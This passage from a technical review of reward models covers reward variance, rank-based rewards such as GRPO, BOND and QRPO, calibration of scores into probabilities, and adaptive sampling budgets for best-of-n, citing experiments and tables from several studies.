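The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient becomes tiny when reward variance is low. That result alone would still allow a slow start followed by rapid progress, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives also become tiny, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The constant in their bound on training time shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length and depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the slowdown scales than for predicting how long a real training run will take.

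Theorem 2 assumes the simple policy with one logit for each answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve true quality by a chosen amount. There is also a very inaccurate reward model with which training achieves the same improvement in a time of order 1/p, where p is the starting probability of some sufficiently good answer. In the fuller version of the theorem, this second result requires the penalty to be weak enough.

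In the proof, the accurate reward model's scores all fall within a tiny interval. The inaccurate model scores the good answer 1 and the others much lower, and it can rank those others in reverse order. With 100 possible answers, its pairwise accuracy can be as low as 2%.

The accurate reward model is ideal for best-of-n, but the inaccurate one would be terrible. If the good answer has a probability of 1%, 96% of samples of four don't contain it, and best-of-4 with the inaccurate model then returns the worst answer in the sample.

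At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so Razin and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't mean accurate reward models are bad for training.

### When a flawed scorer beat the true one

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to about 3 billion. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. In the main experiment, they trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different mix of pairs from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback. They then used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model.

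The researchers made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This kept the order of the answers to every prompt but almost removed the gaps between their scores on that half. They also trained a policy on ArmoRM's original scores. The table shows some of these reward models after the researchers put all the scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
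|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked answers correctly but had shrunken score gaps raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. Even unlimited training would have left the policy almost unchanged on half of the prompts, because with the experiment's penalty of 0.05, a score gap of 0.001 changes the ideal odds between two answers by just 2%.

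In the first couple of epochs (about one pass through the prompts), one of the flawed reward models raised true quality faster than ArmoRM itself did. The lead was larger in a second experiment with Pythia-1B. The lead didn't last, because policies trained on flawed scores stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached the same quality while staying closer to their starting point.

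Part of ArmoRM's slow start may come from how the researchers put the scores on a common scale. They divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts. Only about a quarter of the variance in ArmoRM's scores was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which doesn't help a policy choose between answers. But the general pattern also appeared when they scaled by the variation within prompts instead.

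Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true quality after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate reward model designed to improve the policy slowly. The correlation for reward variance was much weaker in three variations with Pythia-1B, at 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. An average of variance and accuracy had a stronger correlation than variance alone, at 0.94 in the main experiment and 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73 in the variations. These figures are imprecise because there were so few reward models, but they suggest that a reward model needs both properties to train a policy well.

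Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy in the main comparison, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for that increase to yield the highest true quality.

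### What rescaling can fix

If all the scores shrink by the same factor, rescaling fixes the problem completely. For example, multiplying scores of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 by 1,000 restores the original 0, 1 and 2. The experiment had to shrink the scores on only half of the prompts because putting all the scores on a common scale would have undone a uniform change.

However, multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the relative sizes of the gaps. Scores of 0, 1.9 and 2 would still put the middle answer too close to the best one. And if one prompt's gaps are 1,000 times smaller than other prompts' gaps, a multiplier large enough to help that prompt would make the other gaps enormous.

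Noise also limits how much rescaling the scores can help. These experiments estimated the gradient from only two answers to each prompt, and multiplying the scores increases the noise in that estimate as much as the signal. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results. They suggest combining rescaling with more samples per prompt, or training reward models to leave wider margins between answers.

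*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, such as right or wrong, to increase their variance, and reports faster training and better performance. Theorem 1 doesn't explain this result. Noise that averages to zero and is independent of the answer leaves the exact gradient unchanged, because it doesn't separate good answers from bad ones. If the method works, it must be for another reason, such as its effect on exploration or the way the algorithm normalises rewards.

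### Errors that speed training up

Even a reward model with large gaps between its scores can slow training by scoring a mediocre answer accurately. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) simulates a policy that gives the best answer (true quality 1) 5% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 50% of the time, and each of three bad ones (−1) 15% of the time.

When the policy trains on true quality, its average score starts at zero. By the formula for logits, the best answer's logit initially rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mediocre answer gains eight times as fast because the policy already gives it so often. In the simulation, the policy soon gave the mediocre answer almost every time and then stalled, because its answers varied too little for it to learn much from them.

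Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1. The average score is then −0.9, and only the best answer scores above it. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.095 while all the others fall, so the policy shifts probability directly to the best answer.

The same mistake makes best-of-n much worse. With four samples from this policy, correct scores give an average quality of 0.76. Scoring the mediocre answer at −1 lowers the average to 0.14, because that answer then has the same score as the bad ones.

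The policy learns more slowly from the correct scores because their reward variance collapses once it gives the mediocre answer nearly every time. Reward variance at the start doesn't explain the difference, since it is higher with the correct scores (0.82) than with the wrong ones (0.19).

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They assume a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that share no features. If the best and mediocre answers do share features, learning the mediocre one needn't hinder learning the best one and may even be necessary for it. The guaranteed advantage of the helpful error also grows slowly as the best answer gets rarer. Their lower bound on the training time with correct scores is proportional to p^(−14/13), where p is the best answer's starting probability, and their upper bound with the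 helpful error is proportional to 1/p. Making the best answer 1,000 times rarer increases the ratio between these bounds by a factor of only 1.7.

They also identify errors that do little harm. If an answer scores below the policy's average, it generally loses probability whatever its exact score, so mistakes among such answers rarely matter. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives also have little effect, but guaranteeing this requires the answers to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

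Other errors are harmful. The familiar one is giving a bad answer the highest score. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also do harm if the policy produces that answer often, because training can stall there just as it does at a mediocre answer.

This affects whether developers should give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one. The all-or-nothing reward could teach both, but in roughly half of the runs it taught neither, because the model gets no reward until it follows both by chance.

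### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design a measure called harm-aware accuracy. They define ordinary accuracy as the share of test examples in which the preferred answer outscores all the rejected ones. Harm-aware accuracy also counts an example as correct if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt, estimated from ten samples. Suppose the policy's average score is 5, the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 4. The order is wrong, but training will tend to make both answers less likely, so harm-aware accuracy counts the example as correct.

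To test it, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again treating ArmoRM's scores as true quality. The table shows the change in true quality for four of the reward models. The changes are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | +0.374 | +0.457 | +0.218 | +2.257 |
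| InternLM2-1.8B | 82.8% | +0.220 | −1.945 | +0.281 | −0.969 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | +0.238 | +0.362 | +0.213 | +2.179 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | +0.329 | +0.403 | +0.275 | +2.011 |

InternLM2 was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo but made two of the other language models much worse. When a GPT model compared Llama-3.2-1B's answers from before and after training with InternLM2, it chose the new ones less than 1% of the time. GRM was the best of the 13 for three language models and the third worst for OLMo. RM-Gemma had the lowest accuracy but was second best for two of the four language models.

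Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but not well. Its rank correlation with the rise in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. It didn't identify InternLM2 as dangerous for Llama-3.2-1B. InternLM2's harm-aware accuracy there was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that improved the same policy. For Qwen3-1.7B, harm-aware and ordinary accuracy were almost identical for every reward model.

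Low correlations are partly expected, because all the reward models except InternLM2 improved Llama-3.2-1B by between 0.35 and 0.46, so their ranking depends heavily on small differences. But that doesn't explain why neither kind of accuracy predicted the one disastrous result.

Both measures did even worse when Shang and colleagues calculated them on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts, with negative correlations. Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the high scorer on RewardBench 2 from the previous section, was among the four least effective teachers for all four language models.

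## Can reinforcement learning be made to use ranks alone?

Developers can make reinforcement learning less sensitive to the size of the scores by changing the scores before training uses them. The mildest change is to rescale them separately for each prompt, which a popular training algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does already. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and the reward model scores them. *GRRM* (2026), which applies GRPO to machine translation, gives the formula for answer i:

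Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage, Aᵢ, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to a prompt's scores, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any multiplier. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 therefore both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

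But the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. Scores of 0, 1.9 and 2 become advantages of −1.41, 0.65 and 0.76, so training still pushes the middle answer up almost as hard as the best one. With only two answers per prompt, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so GRPO already uses only the order.

### Rewards set by rank

For larger groups, a developer can throw the scores away after sorting the answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, describe a simple version. If an answer's position in a group of G is k, counting the best as 0, its reward is

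1 − 2k/(G − 1)

The best answer gets 1, the worst gets −1, and the others are evenly spaced in between. Three correctly ranked answers get 1, 0 and −1 whether their scores were 2, 1 and 0 or 2, 1.9 and 0.

*GOPO* (2026) argues for using ranks alone because reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is the most reliable thing about them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a 0.6-point gap in scores might reflect a real difference between some answers but mean nothing between others.

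Ranks also discard real gaps in quality between answers. The table shows two groups of four answers, scored by a reward model that predicts their true quality exactly.

| True quality | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage | Rank reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | −0.275, −0.175, −0.075, 0.525 | −0.88, −0.56, −0.24, 1.69 | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 |

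If training only subtracted the mean, it would push the best answer 35 times as strongly in the second group as in the first. With rank rewards, it pushes both equally. Most of this amplification of near-ties comes from standardising, because GRPO's own advantages for the two best answers are already close, at 1.34 and 1.69. Unlike standardising, ranks also flatten large gaps. The answer with a quality of 0.3 is below its group's average of 0.375, so GRPO would make it less likely, but its rank reward is positive.

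We can estimate how much quality is lost by using ranks under the penalised objective from the previous section. Suppose these are the only answers to two prompts, all four are equally likely at the start, and b is 1. The best policy for the rank rewards raises average quality from 0.515 to 0.522 on the first prompt and from 0.375 to 0.586 on the second. Training on true quality, with a penalty that allows the same total movement, would leave the first prompt almost unchanged and raise the second to 0.70. Rank rewards therefore achieve about two-thirds of the improvement that true quality would. They lose very little within the second prompt, where true quality would give 0.60 at the same distance from the start. The loss comes from moving the policy just as far on the first prompt, where there was hardly anything to gain.

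Errors in the reward model's scores make the near-ties worse. If those errors are around 0.05, the order of the first group is close to random, but training would still update the model as strongly as it does on the second. When answers tie exactly, they should share the average of their positions. Otherwise, if three programs pass every test and one fails, sorting them arbitrarily would penalize one of the working programs for no reason.

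### A tournament with no net winner

An answer's rank within a group also depends on which other answers happen to be sampled. An answer that outscores a share u of the policy's answers beats each other answer in its group with probability u, so its average rank reward is 2u − 1 for any group size. But in a group of four, an answer with exactly the median score has a one in eight chance of coming first and the same chance of coming last.

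*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) found ranks from small batches too noisy, so it compared each new output's score with those of the last 4,000 outputs. This works in its setting because the reward depends only on the output. A chatbot's reward also depends on the prompt, so it would need a separate record of scores for each prompt.

Rank rewards also always average zero. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (November 2026) studies a similar reward, the share of its group that an answer beats. It shows that these win rates add up to a constant, so no change to the policy can raise their average. GRPO still changes the policy because it credits each answer with its own wins and treats the other answers as fixed. This isn't necessarily a fault, since beating other answers is a reasonable training goal, but developers have to measure progress some other way because the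 average reward can't show whether training is working.

### Do rank rewards train better policies?

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 1,000 user requests, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They trained the larger model with GRPO and the smaller one with GSPO, a related algorithm. In one version the judge scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 10, in another it ranked the whole group, and in a third it compared every pair. The table shows the results on two public benchmarks, averaged over five runs.

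| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | WritingBench, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | WritingBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 | 7.95 | 49.2 | 7.65 |
| Separate marks | 48.4 | 8.12 | 50.2 | 7.86 |
| Ranking of the group | 49.4 | 8.24 | 50.8 | 8.11 |
| Share of comparisons won | 51.6 | 8.44 | 51.9 | 8.39 |
| Comparisons with cycles removed | 52.9 | 8.56 | 52.5 | 8.37 |

Rankings did slightly better than marks in all four columns, but the Arena-Hard differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On the first turn of a third benchmark, MT-Bench, marks did clearly better for the 14B model (7.93 against 7.33).

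The larger improvement came from switching from rankings to pairwise comparisons, and it has little to do with ranks themselves. If the judge is consistent, four answers win 100%, 67%, 33% and 0% of their comparisons, and GRPO standardises these win rates to the same values as rank rewards. So the improvement presumably came from the judge ordering answers better when it saw them in pairs. The last row supports this explanation. In that test, Liu and colleagues discarded the comparisons that contradicted the best overall order they could find, then rewarded each answer with its wins minus its losses.

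*GOPO* is a more direct test because it converts the reward model's scores to ranks, discarding only their sizes. It reports faster and consistently stronger training than GRPO across tasks, model sizes and reward models, including better win rates with a language model as judge. It also reports that ranks typically make the policy updates larger, especially in small groups, and that the policy moves away from its starting point faster. Some of the advantage could therefore come from larger updates. Comparing the policies at equal distances from the starting point would help separate this effect from the benefit of using ranks.

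### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

A developer can rank each answer against the starting policy's answers instead of the rest of its group. The rank is u, the quantile of the answer's score among the starting policy's answers. A reward calculated from u depends only on the order of the scores.

One choice of reward turns reinforcement learning into best-of-n. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by a number proportional to e^(reward/b). With b = 1 and a reward of

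(n − 1) · log u

that number is e^((n − 1) log u), which is uⁿ⁻¹. Scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, it becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹, exactly the density of best-of-n's choices derived earlier. A fully trained policy would therefore write one answer of the quality that best-of-n gets from n, at a fraction of the cost.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *BOND*, with a small correction for policies that repeat the same answer. They write the reward as log u and the penalty as 1/(n − 1), which gives the same policy and shows that a larger n means a weaker penalty.

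The logarithm makes this reward much more sensitive to differences among bad answers than among good ones. Log u rises by 3.9 from the 1st percentile to the median, but by only 0.7 from the median to the 99th percentile.

Estimating u requires sampling and scoring extra answers from the starting policy, and a large n magnifies any error in the estimate. Sessa and colleagues address this by applying best-of-2 repeatedly. Best-of-2 applied to a policy that already imitates best-of-2 is best-of-4, and M rounds give best-of-2ᴹ. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, compares each new answer with two answers from a slowly updated copy of the policy. An answer that scores below both gets a reward of −log 16, and any other answer gets 0. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, or log 0.5, as in the ideal formula. J-BOND also trains the policy to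 copy the better of the two comparison answers.

On a summarisation task, policies trained to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 stopped improving, starting with the smallest n, while the repeated version kept improving. With Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher scores at a given distance from the starting model than ordinary reinforcement learning on raw scores, at all four penalty strengths tested for the latter. But those scores came from the reward model used for training, so they don't show how much true quality improved. Google used J-BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

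*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) arrived at the same idea at about the same time. It criticises BOND's estimate of log u as crude.

### Other functions of the quantile

The logarithm is only one option. *InfAlign* uses the fact that a policy's win rate against the starting policy is the average u of its answers. The right reward for maximising win rate minus the usual penalty is therefore u itself. If the order is correct, ranks contain all the information needed to aim for a high win rate, though not all that is needed to aim for high average quality.

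*InfAlign* calls u a "calibrated reward", using "calibrated" in a third sense, different from the two used so far. A u of 0.99 means that an answer beats 99% of the starting policy's answers, but it may still be terrible if that policy is.

If the system will apply best-of-4 to the trained policy's answers, occasional excellent answers are more useful than consistently decent ones. *InfAlign* found that e^(10u) suits this case because it rises steeply near the top. If an attacker instead samples four answers and keeps the most harmful, −e^(−10u) works better because it is steepest near the bottom.

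To test these rewards, the researchers estimated u from 100 answers to each prompt, which took about 29% of the training time. With 100 answers, there is a 95% chance that every estimate for a given prompt is within 0.14 of the true value. They trained a PaLM 2 model and used a larger one as the judge. Without selection afterwards, training on u gave better win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness than the competing methods, including training on the raw scores, at the same distance from the starting model. For summaries, it did about as well as the best competing method. With best-of-4 afterwards, the exponential reward beat the best competitor by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries. A version of GRPO with groups of 100 matched the quantile method on ordinary win rate but not after best-of-4.

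### Quantiles make a hard sum easy

Quantiles have a practical advantage even when the scores can be trusted. The formula for the best policy contains the normalising number Z, which depends mostly on rare high-scoring answers. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that for normally distributed scores and b = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z would take around 10⁴⁰ samples. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoid the problem by training on pairs of answers, for which Z cancels out.

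With u as the reward, no estimate is necessary. The quantiles of the starting policy's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, whatever the prompt, so

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(u/b) du = b(e^(1/b) − 1)

QRPO can then train on single answers, moving each answer's b·log(π/π₀) towards u − b·log Z. With b = 0.1, b·log Z is 0.77, so training at first raises the probability of only the top 23% of answers. The resulting policy is close to best-of-n with n roughly 1/b + 1, or 11 here.

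The table compares QRPO with three methods that train on pairs of answers. DPO and SimPO use only which answer won, and REBEL uses the difference between the raw scores. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a public test of chat answers. Each column is one combination of language model and training dataset.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
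|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

REBEL, the only method that used the sizes of the gaps, came last in three columns and was 0.1 points above last place in the fourth. On LeetCode programming problems, where the score was the share of tests passed, QRPO scored 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. The methods differ in more than their use of gaps, so these results are only suggestive.

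The best QRPO models needed only a rough estimate of each training answer's rank. For Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues compared each training answer with one answer from the starting policy, so the estimated quantile could only be 0 or 1. For UltraFeedback, they used three comparison answers. Using more helped when the starting policy had written the training answers, but made little difference when a stronger model had written them, because those answers usually beat all the comparison answers.

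### When the policy outgrows the comparison

That last result points to a weakness of fixed quantiles. Once the policy regularly beats every answer sampled from the starting policy, all its answers have an estimated u of 1, and the reward no longer distinguishes good answers from excellent ones. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the log-quantile signal weakens even earlier, because log u approaches zero as u approaches 1.

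They fix this by also counting the policy's current answers. Suppose two answers in a current group of eight both beat all ten stored answers, but the first beats all seven others in the group and the second beats only six. The estimate from stored answers alone is 1 for both. Weighting all 18 answers equally gives 17/18 for the first and 16/18 for the second.

They tested this on a language model that recommends products, using a standard measure of ranking quality. The untrained model scored 0.0283, best-of-2 scored 0.0380 and best-of-4 scored 0.0470. A model trained to imitate best-of-n scored 0.0333 with a fixed comparison, about half of best-of-2's gain, and 0.0410 with the updated comparison. Imitation can recover much of the benefit of selection without generating several outputs each time the model is used, but neither version matched best-of-4.

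### Do ranks reduce overoptimisation?

Using ranks limits the damage from absurdly high scores. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are flawed but score 50, while the rest score between 0 and 2. With raw scores and b = 1, the best policy under the penalised objective gives a flawed answer almost every time. A policy that imitates best-of-4 gives one about 4% of the time, because it makes no answer more than four times as likely as before.

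Ranks also reduce the effect of an outlier score within a GRPO group. Suppose one flawed answer in a group of eight scores 50 and the seven sound answers score between 0 and 2. The flawed answer's advantage is 2.64, and the others' advantages all fall between −0.44 and −0.32, so training hardly distinguishes the sound answers. With standardised ranks, the flawed answer's advantage falls to 1.53 and the sound answers have clearly different advantages.

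But the flawed answer still comes first. *GRRM* notes more generally that when a reward model puts answers in the wrong order, GRPO's updates push the policy the wrong way, and converting the scores to ranks can't fix the order. A policy that perfectly imitates best-of-n has the same average quality as best-of-n, so if quality falls at large n, the policy's quality falls too. Repeated rounds of imitation make it easy to reach too large an n, because eight rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-256.

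There is little experimental evidence. Sessa and colleagues only conjecture that their reward resists exploitation. *InfAlign* added a phrase to the preferred answers in the training data and then to the rejected answers in the test data. Its calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than ordinary ones, but the experiment didn't test policies trained with them. An exact conversion to quantiles can't change which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, so the higher accuracy probably came from how the calibrated models were trained.

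Matrenok and colleagues found that policies trained with DPO and SimPO showed a bias towards long answers, while those trained with QRPO and REBEL did not, although all four used the same reward model. Since REBEL uses raw score differences, the advantage can't come from ranks. The researchers suggest that the reward model's scores contained a correction for length, and that reducing each pair to a win and a loss removed it.

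A trained policy may also fail to copy the selection it learned from. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) used best-of-n to choose chatbot answers predicted to keep users coming back, then trained policies on the choices. The policies kept the gain in predicted retention, but some changes in behaviour reversed. Selection had made users agree with the chatbot more often, as intended, whereas every trained policy that changed the rate of agreement lowered it. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely. That limit applies to the policy that training aims for, and the policy it produces can differ.

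## Which decisions about sampling need scores with a fixed meaning?

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring candidate even when every candidate is wrong, and the ranking doesn't reveal this. Ranking the candidates for one prompt also isn't enough to decide whether to draw more samples, which of several prompts should get them, or how to combine the scores of several reward models. These decisions require more information than the order of the scores, though not all of them require the same information.

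### Refusing to answer

Suppose a customer-service chatbot should pass a question to a person whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being acceptable. Its reward model was trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The model gives the best answer to a refund question a score of 4.1 and the best answer to a password question a score of 2.3. With a cutoff of 3, the chatbot would send the refund answer and withhold the password answer.

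The training data don't support that rule. Pairwise training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, so a reward model that scored every refund answer 3 points lower would have fitted the comparisons equally well. The best refund answer would then have scored 1.1. A big lead over the other candidates wouldn't show that an answer is good either, because it can be far better than terrible alternatives and still be bad.

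The rule needs the probability that an answer is acceptable. Suppose people check many answers to both questions and find that a refund answer has a 50% chance of being acceptable at a score of 4.5, and a password answer at 0.8. If the probability follows the logistic function σ, the refund answer, which scored 4.1, has a σ(4.1 − 4.5) = 40% chance of being acceptable, and the password answer, which scored 2.3, has a σ(2.3 − 0.8) = 82% chance. The chatbot should therefore accept the password answer and reject the refund answer, which is the reverse of what the fixed cut-off does.

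One way to get this information is to let annotators reject every answer they see, as Rho and Lee (2025) propose in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. They treat rejection as an extra option with a score of zero, so the probability that an annotator picks answer i is

e^(rᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(rⱼ))

If two answers score 1.5 and −0.4, annotators pick the first 73% of the time and the second 11%, and reject both 16% of the time. Adding a constant to both scores now changes these probabilities, because the term for rejection stays fixed at 1. The data therefore determine the level of each prompt's scores, and a score above zero means that annotators would accept the answer more often than reject it. Rho and Lee point out that the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both answers as invalid, but its creators left those pairs out of training.

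A meaningful zero still isn't enough when n is large. If 90% of answers to hard prompts score below zero, a single answer passes 10% of the time, but the best of 16 passes 81% of the time, often because the reward model overrated it. Rho and Lee raise the bar with n by choosing a threshold τ for which

F(τ)ⁿ = F(0)

where F(s) is the share of answers to hard prompts that score at most s. In this example, the threshold for 16 samples is the 99.3rd percentile, which brings the pass rate back to 10%.

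The test used a very small language model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier defined positive continuations as acceptable and also simulated the annotators. As n rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model accepted rose from 104 to 210. With the raised thresholds and sampling in two batches of 16, that number fell to 63, while average quality dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulated annotators chose by exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, so the method might do worse with real people.

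### Turning scores into probabilities

A developer can calibrate an existing pairwise reward model by fitting an increasing curve from its scores to the share of answers that people mark as right. Logistic calibration (Platt scaling) fits the curve σ(a·r + b), where r is the reward model's score, and only has to estimate a and b. Isotonic regression, which Landesberg used, can correct more irregular errors but needs more labels, as Roitman (2026) notes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*.

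The logistic curve keeps the answers in the same order as long as a is positive. An isotonic curve can create ties, but a system can avoid them by using the raw scores to choose the answer and the curve only to decide whether to show it.

No single increasing curve can fix the chatbot example, because every such curve gives a score of 4.1 at least as high a probability as a score of 2.3, and the answer that scores 4.1 is the less reliable one. With a = 0.8 and b = −1.5, for instance, the refund answer gets 86% and the password answer 58%. The curve could still be calibrated across all the chatbot's prompts taken together.

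A curve fitted to randomly chosen answers can also be wrong about the answers that best-of-n selects, because selected and random answers with the same score come from different mixes of prompts. If an answer's score of 2.3 is the highest of 16, its prompt probably gets low scores in general, whereas a random answer with the same score might be mediocre for its prompt. It is safer to fit the curve to selected answers, with the same n that the system will use.

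A single calibration curve works best when the prompts are alike and one policy writes all the answers. If the prompts differ, the developer can fit a separate curve for each kind, or use a model that takes the prompt into account. Roitman adds that the curve goes out of date when reinforcement learning changes the policy, but cites work in which about 50 new labelled examples restored most of the calibration after a change of domain.

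### Giving more samples to the prompts that need them

Calibrated probabilities can also help to set n. If each sample has a probability p of being right, the number needed for a probability C of getting at least one right answer is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 0.99, this gives 2 samples when p is 0.9, 7 when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. If a scorer reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, the system draws 7 samples and has only a 52% chance of getting a right answer among them.

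Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Know What You Don't Know*. They get p from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of just the finished answer. Researchers often interpret its score as the probability that continuing from that step will lead to a right answer. The score for a question before any steps estimates how hard the question is.

Park and colleagues found that the process reward models they tested overestimated how often partial solutions would succeed. To correct this, they had each language model finish many partial solutions several times and counted how often it succeeded. They then retrained the reward model's output layer to predict a range for the success rate, and used the low end of that range to set n, the number of answers to sample. They still used the original scores to choose the answer.

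The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with at most 64 samples per question, for four of the six language models they tested.

| Language model | One sample | n set by original scores | n set by calibrated scores | Always 64 samples | Average n, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 47.6% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 64.4% | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 85.4% | 15 |
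| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 20 |

The original scores were so inflated that the system drew barely more than one sample per question, which left best-of-n almost nothing to choose from. With calibrated scores, the system used 23% to 64% of the full budget across the six language models and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy.

One correction curve can fail because a process reward model gives a question the same score whether a strong or a weak language model will finish the solution. Isotonic regression and other standard corrections could reduce consistent overestimates for a weak model, but they typically failed on harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Park and colleagues' method did better there because it uses the reward model's internal representation of the question and trains a separate correction for each language model.

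On the AIME problems, though, the method saved almost nothing, using 91% to 100% of the budget. Llama-3.2-1B got all 64 samples for every problem, although a single sample was right only 0.4% of the time. If p is the chance that a sample is right, one more sample after the first n adds

p(1 − p)ⁿ

to the chance of having a right answer. After ten samples, this is 0.0005 for p = 0.5, 0.035 for p = 0.1 and 0.001 for p = 0.001. A system with a limited budget should therefore give the next sample to the middle prompt, not to the hardest. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it might be better to refuse the hardest questions or send them to a stronger model.

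*AdaBoN* (2025) makes a similar point about sharing a sampling budget between prompts. In its example, a system has 50 samples to divide between two prompts and earns 1 point for each prompt where it finds a good answer. Giving each prompt 25 samples achieves an expected total of 1.72 points. Drawing a few samples from both before deciding how to divide the rest raises the expected total to 1.87.

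Even with a calibrated p, a system can draw too few samples if it ignores the uncertainty in p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.95. The average is 0.5, for which the formula gives 7 samples to reach a 99% chance of at least one right answer. The actual chance with 7 samples is only 65%, and reaching 99% takes 77. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) handles this by predicting a distribution for p and averaging the chance of success over it.

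With their method, the two strongest language models came close to their best accuracy on MATH-500 using about a tenth of the maximum budget of 64 samples. With uncalibrated scores, the number of samples hardly varied and accuracy stayed flat. Calibration on AIME remained poor. For R1-Qwen-7B, the expected calibration error fell from 0.77 to 0.42, so predicted success rates were still off by 42 percentage points on average. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald also warn that calibration can't make up for a scorer's unreliable ranking.

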